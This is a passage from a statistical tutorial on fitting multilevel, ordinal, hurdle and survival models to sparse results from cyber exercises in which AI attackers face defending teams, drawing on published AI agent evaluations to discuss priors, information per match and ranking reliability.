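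Related problems occur with more units. Sterzinger and Kosmidis studied an ecological experiment, with 80 observations in ten blocks, in which sea stars attacked coral defended by crabs, shrimp, both or neither. With one odd observation removed, the maximum likelihood estimates of the defenders' effects were infinite, but the software stopped early and reported finite values. Two optimisation routines gave 15.9 and 15.4 logits for the same baseline. Maximum likelihood failed or gave extreme values in 9.25% of 10,000 simulated repetitions of the full experiment.

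*A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models* (Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues, 2013) proposes a penalty for linear models that rules out a spread of zero but is otherwise weak. The default penalty adds the logarithm of σ to the log-likelihood. When maximum likelihood gives zero, the penalised estimate lies about one standard error above zero, so it remains compatible with the data. When the teams in the invented data are analysed alone, the same penalty moves the estimated spread from 0 to about 1 logit.

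The blme package applies this idea to wins and losses and also has default priors for fixed effects. Sterzinger and Kosmidis found that these priors pulled the estimates too strongly towards zero in the coral experiment and did not prevent extremely large spreads. The results also depended on the choice of reference treatment. The estimated protection from having both crabs and shrimp was 4.7 logits with one reference and 5.8 with another. Putting priors on each attacker's difference from A1 could cause the same problem. Sterzinger and Kosmidis designed a softer penalty that avoids both infinite estimates and this dependence on the reference.

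### Choosing a prior for a spread

Penalties of this kind give a single best estimate of each spread. A full Bayesian analysis instead averages the results over all plausible spreads, weighting each by its prior probability and by how well it fits the data. An attacker's interval then includes the uncertainty about how much to pool. With four units, however, the choice of prior affects the results.

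*Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) shows that some priors meant to be neutral can strongly influence the estimated spread. The data can never rule out a spread (σ) of zero, because the likelihood levels off at a positive value as σ approaches zero. A prior concentrated near zero can therefore dominate the estimate. One such prior, the inverse-gamma with both parameters set to 0.001, was once common in software examples. In data on exam coaching in eight schools, it pushed the estimated spread strongly towards zero.

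A flat prior on σ worked well for the eight schools but poorly when Gelman kept only the first three, because it did not rule out implausibly large spreads. He expected a flat prior to overestimate σ with fewer than about five groups, as in an exercise with four teams, and this leads to too little pooling. He recommended the half-t family instead. A half-t is the positive half of a t distribution, nearly flat near zero and declining gently for large values. The half-Cauchy is its heaviest-tailed common member, and Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, also argued for using it in place of the inverse-gamma. In the simulations in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), half-t priors mostly gave less bias, although inverse-gamma priors gave shorter intervals with similar coverage.

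Penalized-complexity priors treat a spread of zero as the simplest model and require evidence for a larger one. For a random effect, the prior on σ is an exponential distribution. The analyst sets its rate with one statement, such as "there is a 5% chance that the spread exceeds 2 logits". These priors favour strong pooling when data are scarce, which is risky if an exceptional attacker is the main concern.

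Scales such as 2.5 are hard to interpret until we translate them into matches. The table gives the median and 95th percentile of four priors. Its last column gives the chance that an attacker one spread above average beats average opposition when the baseline is 0 and the spread is at its median.

| Prior for a spread | Median | 95th percentile | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-t, 3 degrees of freedom, scale 2.5 | 1.9 | 8.0 | 87% |
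| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 1.0 | 12.7 | 73% |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 66% |
| Exponential, 5% chance above 2 | 0.46 | 2.0 | 61% |

The first row is the default in current versions of brms. This prior gives a 5% chance that the spread exceeds 8 logits, in which case an attacker one spread above average would almost never lose to average opposition. This would hardly matter with hundreds of attackers, because the data would rule out such values, but data from four attackers, one of them with a perfect record, can't firmly rule them out.

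### Testing a prior on simulated matches

A single spread can look reasonable while the combination of all three produces absurd exercises. The analyst can check this before seeing any results:

1. Draw a baseline and three spreads from their priors.
2. Draw four attackers, four teams and four networks from populations with those spreads.
3. Work out the attacker's chance in each scheduled match and draw a win or a loss.
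4. Repeat this a few thousand times and ask people who know such exercises whether the simulated results look believable.

In brms, one extra argument makes the program ignore the results and draw from the priors alone:

```
brm(success ~ 1 + (1 | attacker) + (1 | defender) + (1 | network),
    family = bernoulli, data = matches,
    prior = c(prior(normal(0, 1.5), class = "Intercept"),
              prior(normal(0, 1), class = "sd")),
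    sample_prior = "only")
```

The two priors can be compared by the share of pairings in which one side has more than a 90% chance of winning. With a baseline of 0 and all three spreads at 1.9, the median of the brms default prior, that share is about half. With all three spreads at 0.67, the median of the half-normal prior, it is about 6%. Few organisers would pay for a live exercise if they believed that half of the matches were nearly decided in advance.

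A half-normal prior with scale 1 may be too narrow for the attackers if an exercise includes AI models from several generations. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, which suggests a gap of several logits on that network. The analyst could give the attackers' spread a wider prior than the teams' spread, or include generation as a predictor.

### Borrowing spreads from other evaluations

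Four teams are too few to estimate their population's spread, but an earlier exercise with forty teams might provide a usable estimate on which to centre a prior. If the earlier estimate was 0.8 logits, a normal prior on log σ with mean log 0.8 and standard deviation 0.35 puts 95% of the probability on a spread σ between 0.4 and 1.6. This prior is much more informative than any default, and data from the current exercise can still shift the estimate away from 0.8.

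A spread borrowed from earlier tests has to measure the same thing as the spread in the live exercise. Runs against undefended networks can suggest how much AI attackers differ, but not how much human teams differ. Even for attackers, the spread may change once defenders are present, because noisy activity that doesn't matter on an undefended network may give an attacker away. The borrowed spread will also be too large if the earlier test covered every available AI model and the live exercise includes only the best four, because those four will be more alike. The statistical model will then pool their estimates too little.

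An estimated spread also depends on which other effects the model includes. In the probit model that Bellio and colleagues use (a close relative of the logit model), leaving out the column effects divides the apparent spread of the row effects by √(1 + σ_B²), where σ_B is the spread of the omitted effects. On the logit scale, leaving out teams with a spread of 1 logit reduces the apparent spread of attackers by about 14%. A spread from an analysis that left out defenders or networks is therefore too small for the full match equation. A standard deviation calculated directly from raw win rates is too large, because it includes luck.

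The model can also estimate the spreads jointly, so that each one helps to estimate the others. Gelman analysed a Latin-square experiment with nine variance components, several of them based on only four degrees of freedom. He gave the nine spreads a common half-Cauchy distribution and estimated its scale from the data. Most of the medians stayed similar, but the highest plausible values fell sharply. The invented exercise has only three spreads, too few to estimate their common distribution well, so this approach becomes more useful when the model also includes terms for rounds and pairs.

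### Checking the computation and reporting the prior

The brms package explores plausible values by taking many small random steps. When a spread may be close to zero, the sampler can get stuck in the narrow region where all the effects of that kind are close to zero too. The usual solution, which brms applies automatically, is the non-centred parametrization. It writes each ability as a_i = σ_A × z_i and samples σ_A and the standardised values z_i. The model is the same, but the sampler can change the spread without moving every ability separately.

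The analyst should still run several independent chains and check that they agree. The usual measure of agreement, R-hat, should be below about 1.01. Warnings about divergent transitions mean the sampler may have missed part of the plausible region, often the part near a spread of zero. Luettgau and colleagues require a series of such checks before anyone interprets an AI evaluation, and they consider the extra work a drawback of the method.

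Statisticians disagree about whether to fit a model to data sets this small. Luettgau and colleagues recommend Bayesian multilevel models even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Arawjo (2026) says in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that GLMMs are hard to fit to small AI evaluations, and his software reports no statistics below 15 items. A fixed minimum protects users from overinterpreting tiny samples, but for live exercises it would often mean reporting nothing about individual attackers, and readers would then rely on raw win rates. A model with a stated prior is better, provided the report shows how much the conclusions depend on that prior.

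The simplest way is to repeat the analysis with a narrower and a wider prior and show the results side by side. In the invented data, an attacker spread of 0.5 logits puts A1 about 0.6 logits above A4, a spread of 1 puts it 1.6 above, and a spread of 2 puts it 2.9 above. The probability that A1 is stronger changes much less, from roughly 83% to 94% to 97%. An organiser can therefore say that A1 is probably stronger than A4 under all three spreads, but should report the gap only alongside the assumed spread.

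## How much is gained by scoring more than win or loss?

When matches are scarce, an organiser should learn as much as possible from each one. Range logs usually show how far the attacker got, which flags it took and when the defenders noticed, but scoring the match only as a win or loss discards this information.

Counting completed steps can separate attackers that have the same win rate. The attack on The Last Ones, AISI's undefended corporate network, has 32 steps, which AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates would take a person 20 hours. In these first tests, from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average but never finished, so its win rate is the same as that of a program that fails at the first step.

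Averaging steps can mislead because they aren't equally hard. A lead of six steps could be large or small in logits, depending on which six they are. In a tutorial on ordered outcomes, Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) warn that treating ordered categories as evenly spaced numbers can hide real differences, reverse them or produce false ones.

### Ordered stages

Suppose the organisers sort the results of a match into five stages. At stage 0 the attacker never leaves its entry point, at 1 it has a working login, at 2 it controls a second machine, at 3 it has administrator rights, and at 4 it reaches the goal. The cumulative logit model keeps the three effects and replaces the baseline with one threshold t_c for each stage above 0:

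logit P(attacker reaches stage c or beyond) = a_i − d_j − s_k − t_c

The thresholds rise from stage to stage. For stage 4 alone, this is the win-or-loss equation with m = −t_4. If the thresholds are −1.39, −0.41, 0.41 and 1.39, an average attacker facing average opposition is equally likely to end at any of the five stages. An attacker one logit better gets further:

| Reaches at least | Average attacker | One logit better |
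|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 80% | 92% |
| Stage 2 | 60% | 80% |
| Stage 3 | 40% | 64% |
| Stage 4 (goal) | 20% | 40% |

The proportional odds assumption is that the extra logit multiplies the odds by 2.7 in every row. An attacker that is very good at stealing passwords but poor at everything afterwards would violate it.

In brms, the only change to the formula is that `stage` replaces `success`, and the family becomes `cumulative("logit")`. The random effects matter as much as before, because crossed matches are not independent observations. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), a guide to ordinal regression for human–computer interaction research, explains that the model without random effects assumes independence.

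Rasch modellers usually compare neighbouring stages instead, so that a_i − d_j − s_k − t_c is the logit of ending at stage c rather than at stage c − 1, given that the match ended at one of the two. The partial credit model gives every network its own thresholds, while the rating scale model gives all networks the same threshold spacing and lets them differ only in overall difficulty. With four networks and five stages, the partial credit model needs 16 parameters for the networks and thresholds and the rating scale model needs 7, so the rating scale model is the more realistic choice for 16 matches. Bürkner and Vuorre use the name "rating scale model" for a stricter version with equally spaced thresholds.

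These models preserve Rasch's sufficiency, so if the thresholds and the opposition are known, the sum of an attacker's stage numbers contains all the information in the data about its ability. A logit has a larger effect here than in the cumulative model. One extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of ending at stage 4 rather than stage 0 by e⁴, or about 55, so abilities from the two models are not comparable.

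The thresholds can also come out in the wrong order. This happens when few matches end at a middle stage, for example because an attacker with a working login nearly always goes on to take a second machine. David Andrich, who developed the rating scale model, took this as a sign that the categories were out of order. Bürkner and Vuorre side with a later proof that reversed thresholds don't imply this. An organiser therefore doesn't need to merge or renumber stages just because their thresholds are reversed.

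### Each stage as a fresh hurdle

An attacker can't use administrator rights to reach the goal before it has them. The continuation-ratio model builds in this order by giving each stage its own test:

logit P(attacker passes hurdle c, given that it got that far) = a_i − d_j − s_k − h_c

Here h_c is the height of the hurdle. If an attacker has an even chance of passing each of four hurdles, it reaches the goal in 6% of matches. An attacker one logit better passes each hurdle 73% of the time and reaches the goal in 29% of matches.

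Ordinary software can fit this model if the data have one row for each hurdle attempted. A match that ends at the third hurdle becomes three rows with results 1, 1 and 0. It has no row for the fourth hurdle, because the attacker never faced it. In lme4, the formula is:

```
passed ~ 0 + hurdle + (1 | attacker) + (1 | defender) + (1 | network)
```

This layout makes it easy to let an effect differ between hurdles. A team's experience might matter little at the first login but a lot once the attacker starts moving between machines. In a cumulative model, letting a predictor's effect differ between stages can lead to negative probabilities, as Bürkner and Vuorre point out.

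The hurdle model describes an intrusion more naturally than the cumulative model, which treats the stages as ranges of a single underlying quantity. The cumulative model is still useful when the stages only roughly grade how badly the network was damaged. If both models seem plausible, the analyst can fit both and check whether they give the same ranking of attackers.

### Information per match

An even match scored as a win or a loss carries 0.25 units of information about ability. The equivalent for the cumulative model takes three steps to derive:

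1. Let F_c be the probability of ending at stage c or below. Raising the attacker's ability by a small amount δ lowers F_c by F_c(1 − F_c)δ.
2. The probability of ending exactly at stage c, written π_c, is F_c − F_(c−1). It therefore changes by π_c(F_c + F_(c−1) − 1)δ.
3. The information is the sum of the squared changes, each divided by π_c and by δ². This simplifies to (1 − Σπ_c³)/3.

With two outcomes, the formula gives p(1 − p), as before. With K equally likely outcomes, it gives (1 − 1/K²)/3:

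| Equally likely outcomes | Information per match | Gain over win or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | – |
| 3 | 0.296 | 19% |
| 5 | 0.320 | 28% |
| 10 | 0.330 | 32% |
| Unlimited | 0.333 | 33% |

Medical statisticians use the same expression to plan trials. University of Virginia Library's *Power and Sample Size Calculations for Ordered Categorical Data* applies Whitehead's 1993 method to patients whom a doctor rates as very good, good, moderate or poor. *Unified and Simple Sample Size Calculations for Individual or Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) reports that, with very few categories, an approximation in the method's derivation makes it overestimate the number of patients needed.

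For evenly balanced matches, finer scoring is worth at most one extra match for every three played. With a spread of 1 logit, scoring five stages instead of win or loss raises the weight on an attacker's own four matches from 0.50 to 0.56. This slightly overstates the benefit because the analyst has to estimate the thresholds from the same matches.

The gain is much larger when one side wins almost every match. Suppose strong teams let the attacker reach its goal in only 5% of matches. A match scored as a win or a loss then carries 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 units of information. If 50%, 20%, 15% and 10% of all matches end at stages 0, 1, 2 and 3, the staged score carries 0.2875 units, about six times as much. The weight on four matches rises from 0.16 to 0.53.

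Finer scoring helps only when it divides the more common result. If 95% of attacks fail at the entry point, dividing the successful 5% into two grades adds little information. When attackers nearly always win, recording how far the failed attacks got also adds little, and the organisers need to grade the wins, for example by speed.

The hurdle model measures ability on a different scale, but the pattern is similar. If there are four equally hard hurdles and the attacker wins 6% of its matches, recording the stage it reaches gives 76% more information than recording only the win or loss. If the attacker passes each hurdle 84% of the time, it wins half its matches and the gain is only 4%.

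### Thirty-two steps are not thirty-two matches

Counting every step on The Last Ones as a separate result would overstate the evidence, because it would turn ten runs into 320 results. Mythos Preview would then score 220 out of 320 against 160 for Opus 4.6, an apparent lead of nearly five standard errors.

The published results rule out independent steps. If each step were a separate trial with an average success rate of 22/32, the chance of completing all 32 in one run would be at most about 1 in 160,000. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in three of its ten runs. Its other seven runs must have averaged only about 18 steps, compared with Opus 4.6's average of 16, so most of its lead comes from the three complete runs.

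The standard correction for grouped results in trial design multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ(k − 1), where k is the number of results in a group and ρ is the correlation between them. Three of Mythos Preview's runs completed all 32 steps and the other seven averaged 18, which implies a ρ of at least about 0.2. At 0.2, the factor for 32 steps is 7.2, so a run gives as much information as four to five independent results. If Opus 4.6's runs varied as much, Mythos Preview's lead is less than two standard errors. Mythos Preview is probably still the stronger attacker, but the evidence from ten runs each is much weaker than 320 steps each would suggest.

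Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that their attacker took 67 of 164 flags on eight undefended networks. It completely solved all the small and medium-sized networks, so the outcomes for flags on the same network tended to match. The effective sample size for judging how the attacker would do on other networks is therefore closer to 8 than to 164.

The correction in a mixed model is one more random effect, `(1 | match)`, which gives each match its own shift in logits. The shift covers whatever helped or hurt the attacker throughout that match, such as an early lucky guess or a defender who was away from the screen. With this term included, twenty successes in one match count as weaker evidence of ability than twenty spread over twenty matches.

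The match effect is easiest to estimate when the attacker can try the tasks in any order, because each match then contains a mixture of successes and failures. When the steps form a strict chain, every match contains a run of successes and at most one failure, so it is hard to distinguish a large match effect from changes in difficulty along the chain. In that case it is safer to group the steps into a few stages and record the furthest stage reached as the match's single result. AISI's chart of The Last Ones already marks the main milestones, which would be natural stages.

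### Time to detection

In its April report, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the most capable models. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra have identical win rates, but Zorz reports that the median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

Survival models, which medical researchers developed for times until death or relapse, analyse such data. Their central quantity is the hazard, the rate at which an event happens among cases where it has not happened yet. For detection, the model is:

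log hazard of detection at time t = b(t) − a_i + d_j + s_k

The baseline b(t) can change during the match. The other signs are reversed because detection is bad for the attacker. A higher a_i therefore still favours the attacker, and a higher d_j still favours the defenders. Random effects in a survival model are called frailties because in medicine they describe patients who are more vulnerable than their records suggest.

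*Resources for Ordinal Regression Models* explains that, under this model, a difference between two teams raises the intruder's probability of remaining undetected to a power. If an average team fails to detect the intruder in half of its two-hour matches, a team with twice the hazard (a strength of 0.69) fails in 0.5² = 25% of them.

Matches that end without detection are censored, so the analyst knows only that detection would have taken longer than the match lasted. Leaving them out can reverse a conclusion. Bürkner and Vuorre analysed the first marriages of 1,597 American women. Among marriages that had ended in divorce, those of women who married younger had lasted longer. When the analysis included women who were still married, marrying older went with a lower risk of divorce. Women who had married older were more likely to be still married when surveyed, so the first analysis had left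 out many of the successful late marriages. In a cyber exercise, dropping the undetected matches would remove the stealthiest attacks.

The analyst can include them by cutting each match into ten-minute intervals, with one row per interval until detection. An intruder caught in the 35th minute contributes 0, 0, 0 and 1, and one that stays hidden for two hours contributes twelve zeros. This is the hurdle model again, with time intervals as hurdles. Changing the link from logit to `cloglog` makes it a survival model. The rows can also include facts that change during the match, such as how many machines the attacker holds.

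If a match ends as soon as the attacker wins, any later detection goes unobserved. This censoring is related to the attacker's ability, because fast attackers give the defenders less time to notice them. Organisers can avoid the problem by letting the match run to its time limit even after the attacker has won. Otherwise, the analyst should model success and detection as competing events.

Exact detection times add little when about half of the intrusions go undetected. If the hazard of detection is constant, they give only 4% more information than recording whether each intrusion was detected. The gain is 53% when the defenders detect 90% of intrusions.

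Time to eviction works the same way, with the clock starting at detection, but the organisers have to define eviction carefully. In the exercise that Nyberg and colleagues ran, the defenders could neither see nor control the attacker's entry machine, so they could never remove the attacker completely. Organisers of an exercise like that could define eviction as the attacker losing every machine except the entry machine.

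### Getting in and staying hidden

Combining stages and detection times in one score assumes that the same ability drives both. An attacker that scans every machine at full speed may complete many stages against an inattentive team but almost none against a watchful one, while a patient attacker may do about equally well against both. In a model with only one ability per attacker, this difference looks like an interaction between attackers and defenders.

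The alternative is to give attacker i an intrusion ability a_i in the equation for stages and a stealth ability h_i in the equation for detection. The model draws the two abilities from a joint normal distribution and estimates their correlation. If attackers that get in easily also tend to stay hidden, a good record of intrusions raises the estimate of stealth for an attacker with few detection results.

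Defenders may also need two scores. On the enterprise network, the small AI defender alias2-mini noticed the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but failed to protect the network. In Nyberg and colleagues' tests against the more exploratory attacker, with simulated employees at work, the automated defender Vejde and the human operators had nearly equal intrusion costs (1,815 and 1,806), but Vejde's cost in lost service was almost 12 times as high as the humans'.

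Stealth can be measured only if someone is monitoring the network. The Last Ones did not penalize attackers for setting off alerts, so its step counts measure only intrusion ability.

Four attackers are also too few to estimate the correlation between the two abilities. Even if we knew both abilities exactly for all four and their sample correlation was 0.5, the 95% interval for the population correlation would run from about −0.9 to 0.99. In an exercise that small, the prior would determine how much the estimate of one ability affects the estimate of the other. It is better to fit the two equations separately and publish two rankings, one for getting in and one for staying hidden.

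## What have models of this kind found in real data?

Most of the evidence from fitted models comes from AI agents working on tasks with no active defender. It can show how widely the estimated effects tend to vary, whether adjusted rankings hold in other settings and how well the models work with sparse results, but not how much human defenders differ.

### How large are the spreads?

Hardy and colleagues fitted one model to 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which has nine benchmarks covering areas such as web browsing, scientific programming and customer service. The runs involve 54 language models, 13 scaffolds and 1,117 tasks, and each run ended in success or failure. The same language model at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two models. All the effects are random, and their standard deviations have the default brms prior.

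| Effect | Number of units or combinations | Spread (logits) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 9 | 2.45 | 1.39–4.21 |
| Task within a benchmark | 1,117 | 2.41 | 2.25–2.58 |
| Task by scaffold | 2,394 | 1.03 | 0.93–1.14 |
| Task by model | 18,856 | 0.88 | 0.75–1.01 |
| Scaffold | 13 | 0.79 | 0.06–1.74 |
| Model | 54 | 0.78 | 0.52–1.07 |
| Benchmark by scaffold | 21 | 0.69 | 0.06–1.43 |
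| Benchmark by model by scaffold | 287 | 0.55 | 0.24–0.79 |
| Benchmark by model | 182 | 0.52 | 0.12–0.80 |
| Model by scaffold | 209 | 0.36 | 0.05–0.61 |

Tasks vary far more in difficulty than models do in ability. On a task where an average model succeeds 50% of the time, a model one standard deviation better succeeds 69% of the time. If the task is one standard deviation harder, the average model succeeds only 8% of the time. If networks varied as much as these tasks, an attacker's win rate would depend mainly on which networks it was assigned.

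The interactions between models and tasks are about as large as the differences in general ability between models. Two models of equal general ability differ on a given task by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.2 logits (√2 × 0.88). A gap of that size raises a 50% chance of success to 78%. Many of these differences would look like luck in a live exercise where each attacker plays each network once.

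The interval for the standard deviation of scaffold effects runs from almost zero to a very large value. If we knew the effects of 13 scaffolds exactly, the 95% interval would be 0.72 to 1.65 times their standard deviation. The actual interval is much wider, mainly because 11 of the 13 scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to tell whether a scaffold is good in general or suits its own benchmark. The same problem would arise if each defending team protected only one network.

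The results don't depend on any one language model. When the researchers left out each of the 54 in turn and refitted the decomposition with faster, non-Bayesian software, the share of the total variance due to models stayed between 2.8% and 3.6%. Leaving out benchmarks mattered more. The estimated reliability of the ranking fell most without CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce results from scientific papers, because it best separates strong models from weak ones. In an exercise with four networks, the ranking could likewise depend mostly on one informative network.

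*I used safety benchmarks to test agentic scaffolding*, a separate analysis of AI safety benchmarks, attributes 19.3% of the variance to the choice of benchmark and 0.4% to the scaffold. In the refits by Hardy and colleagues that left out one language model at a time, the average shares were 25.9% and 2.0%. The safety analysis also estimates the reliability of any overall safety score from its data as exactly zero, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.752. It concludes that reporting each benchmark separately is a mathematical necessity, but the interval means that a fairly reliable score is also compatible with the data. The zero estimate alone is weak evidence that the score has no reliability, just as an estimated spread of zero is weak evidence that there is no variation.

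These spreads would make a poor prior for live matches, because a defending team works against the attacker and reacts to it, whereas a scaffold works with the language model. The leaderboard's tasks also range from finding a gym with early classes to solving olympiad programming problems, so they probably differ more than a handful of networks on one cyber range. The finding most likely to carry over is that interactions are too large to ignore. If an exercise has enough matches, its model should include a term for each combination of attacker and network.

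### Would the ranking survive different opposition?

Hardy and colleagues measure this with a reliability coefficient, the share of the variance in the scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked. It is 1 if a new evaluation of the same design would give the same order, and 0 if the order is all noise. For language models on one benchmark, the coefficient is

V(model) / [V(model) + V(task by model)/n_t + V(model by scaffold)/n_s + 3.29/(n_t × n_s)],

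where V is a variance (the square of a spread), n_t is the number of tasks and n_s is the number of scaffolds. The 3.29 is π²/3, the variance of chance on the logit scale. Differences in difficulty between tasks don't appear, because a hard task lowers every model's score equally if all the models attempt it.

Across the nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems (a model with its scaffold) but between 0.148 and 0.841 for models alone. The gap was largest on Online-Mind2Web, where reliability was 0.974 for systems and 0.148 for models. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability for models only to 0.153, because the benchmark had only two scaffolds and more tasks don't reduce the error from model-by-scaffold interactions.

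Treating an attacker as a complete system avoids this problem, but a similar one remains with the defenders. An organiser usually wants to know whether the attackers would finish in the same order against other teams. Hardy and colleagues calculated the equivalent for scaffolds, which is how similarly the models rank under two randomly chosen scaffolds on the same tasks. The agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (0.631 to 0.947). If defending teams differ in the same way, playing more matches against the same two teams will not show which attacker is better in general.

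Variety reduces this error. With the same total number of tasks, spreading them over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected reliability of the model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. The spreads in the table show why. With one benchmark, one scaffold and unlimited tasks, the reliability is

0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30) = 0.46.

The 0.27 and 0.30 are the variances of the interactions that involve the benchmark. Using nine benchmarks divides both by nine, which raises the result to 0.76. Using a variety of benchmarks also saves money. The full set of runs cost more than $47,000, but running about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71.

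The same formula shows roughly how many live matches a ranking needs. Suppose the spread is 0.78 for attackers, 0.88 for attacker-by-network effects and 0.36 for attacker-by-team effects. In the invented rotation, each of an attacker's four matches brings a new team and a new network, so the error variance is (0.77 + 0.13 + 3.29)/4 = 1.05 and the reliability is 0.37. A reliability of 0.75 would take about 21 matches per attacker, all against different teams on different networks. If every match took place on one network, the reliability could never exceed 0.44, however many teams took part. For a general ranking of attackers, a match against a new team on a new network is more useful than a rematch, although only a rematch can separate a pairing effect from luck.

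### When does adjustment change the order?

If every agent attempts every task equally often, a Rasch model ranks the agents in the same order as their raw scores. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) provide a security example in *CWE-bench*. They planted vulnerabilities in 250 open-source projects and asked 11 AI agents to find and repair them, without telling the agents what or where the vulnerabilities were. A repair counts only if it blocks the exploit and the software still works. The agents repair code instead of attacking networks, but as with attacks, each result depends on the agent's ability and the task's difficulty.

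Each agent made four attempts at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, passing 67.1% of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra came fourth with 64.2%, just behind Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon. The estimated abilities must follow the same order because every agent faced the same tasks, but the model is still useful because it places agents and tasks on one scale. On a task of median difficulty, the predicted success rates are 77% for the top four agents, 61% for the middle two and 42% for the other five. The gap between the top and bottom groups is about 1.5 logits. The strongest agent has less than an even chance of passing on 66 of the tasks (95% interval 48 to 78).

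The ability intervals of the top four overlap, so the data don't clearly separate them, but this doesn't show that they are equal. Luettgau and colleagues propose that two AI models perform equivalently if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies inside the wider one. This rule can mislead when there are few matches. Suppose attackers have a spread of 1 logit and play average opposition with a baseline of 0. An attacker that has won 1 of 2 matches has an interval of about −1.6 to 1.6. One that has won 14 of 20 has an interval of about −0.2 to 1.5, which lies inside the first. Under the rule, they would count as equivalent, although the second attacker's lead could be anything from −1.1 to 2.5 logits. To show equivalence, an analyst should instead decide how small a difference is negligible, then check whether the whole interval for the difference falls within that limit.

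The top places in CWE-bench also depend on the choice of tasks. Models rank similarly overall on the 100 public tasks and the 150 unpublished ones, with a rank correlation of 0.82. But Gemini 4 Argon leads on the public tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder tie for first on the unpublished ones. The leader also varies by type of weakness.

A single ability doesn't fully describe these agents either. In a Rasch model, two agents with nearly the same ability should have nearly the same number of tasks on which some attempts pass and others fail. Claude Opus 5.5 had 66 such tasks and GPT-6 Astra had 44, a gap of more than two standard errors. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent, passing all four attempts on 138 tasks compared with 132 for Claude Opus 5.5, but it gained less from retries. An attacker with GPT-6 Astra's pattern would be more predictable on each network than you would expect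 from its overall ability.

Adjustment can change the order of models when the data are incomplete. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has many gaps, so a model's raw average depends partly on where and how it ran. Hardy and colleagues tested whether the raw averages or the adjusted abilities agreed better with four benchmarks outside the leaderboard. If an outside benchmark overlapped with one on the leaderboard, they removed the leaderboard one before fitting. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

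| Outside benchmark | Models in common | τ, raw average | τ, adjusted ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | 7 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| τ²-bench | 6 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The average rises from 0.46 to 0.79. Ignoring ties, the adjusted abilities therefore put about 89% of pairs in the same order as the outside benchmarks, compared with 73% for the raw averages. Adjustment helped on all four, and leaving out any one language model never reversed the direction.

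The evidence is thin, however, because three of the comparisons involve only six or seven models. On τ²-bench, the 95% interval is −0.52 to 0.85 for the raw average and 0.38 to 0.98 for the adjusted ability. All four intervals for the improvement include zero. An analysis of all 52 outside results together gives 0.43 for the raw average (0.27 to 0.57) and 0.63 for the adjusted ability (0.51 to 0.73). Adjustment probably helps on a leaderboard this uneven, but the size of the gain is uncertain. There would be much less for adjustment to correct in a balanced rotation.

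### How do the models cope with few results?

Luettgau and colleagues built HiBayES partly for evaluations with few data points, but all three of their examples have thousands. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions, with an estimated success rate of 47%, and 6,768 reasoning questions, with an estimated rate of 84%. A plain average over all the answers would be about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical model's estimate of the overall rate is midway between the two domains' rates, with an interval that covers both. An attacker that has played most of its matches on one easy network needs the same correction. If it has played on only two networks, the estimate of its general ability should be just as uncertain.

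Their second example compared the same model with GPT-4o on four sets of questions. The hierarchical model and ordinary t-tests both showed GPT-4o doing better on the same two sets. Each set had at least 257 questions, so partial pooling moved the estimates only slightly. Results like these show that the method does little harm when data are plentiful, but they give little evidence of how it performs on data as sparse as those from live matches.

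The third example used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for general AI assistants. Four language models, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort, made about ten attempts per task, giving 11,650 results. On most tasks, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. An ordinary binomial model fits this pattern badly, so the researchers also tried a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate and lets many of those rates be close to 0 or 1. AISI reports that the beta-binomial model fitted better and that more reasoning effort improved some language models' performance.

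If live matches behave the same way, repeating a match on the same network will usually repeat the result. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy would then be strong evidence of how it performs on that network, but weak evidence of how it would perform on others. Treating the runs as 12 independent tests of general ability would make the estimate of that ability look far more precise than it is.

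A 2026 follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compares hierarchical models with three simpler ways of measuring uncertainty. The naive confidence interval treats all results as independent. The item-level bootstrap repeatedly resamples individual items and measures how much the estimate varies. The cluster bootstrap resamples whole groups of related results instead, which preserves the dependence within each group.

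The naive interval and the item-level bootstrap did not account for the grouping and gave biased estimates, which can make two AI models look different when they are not. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. On the agentic benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

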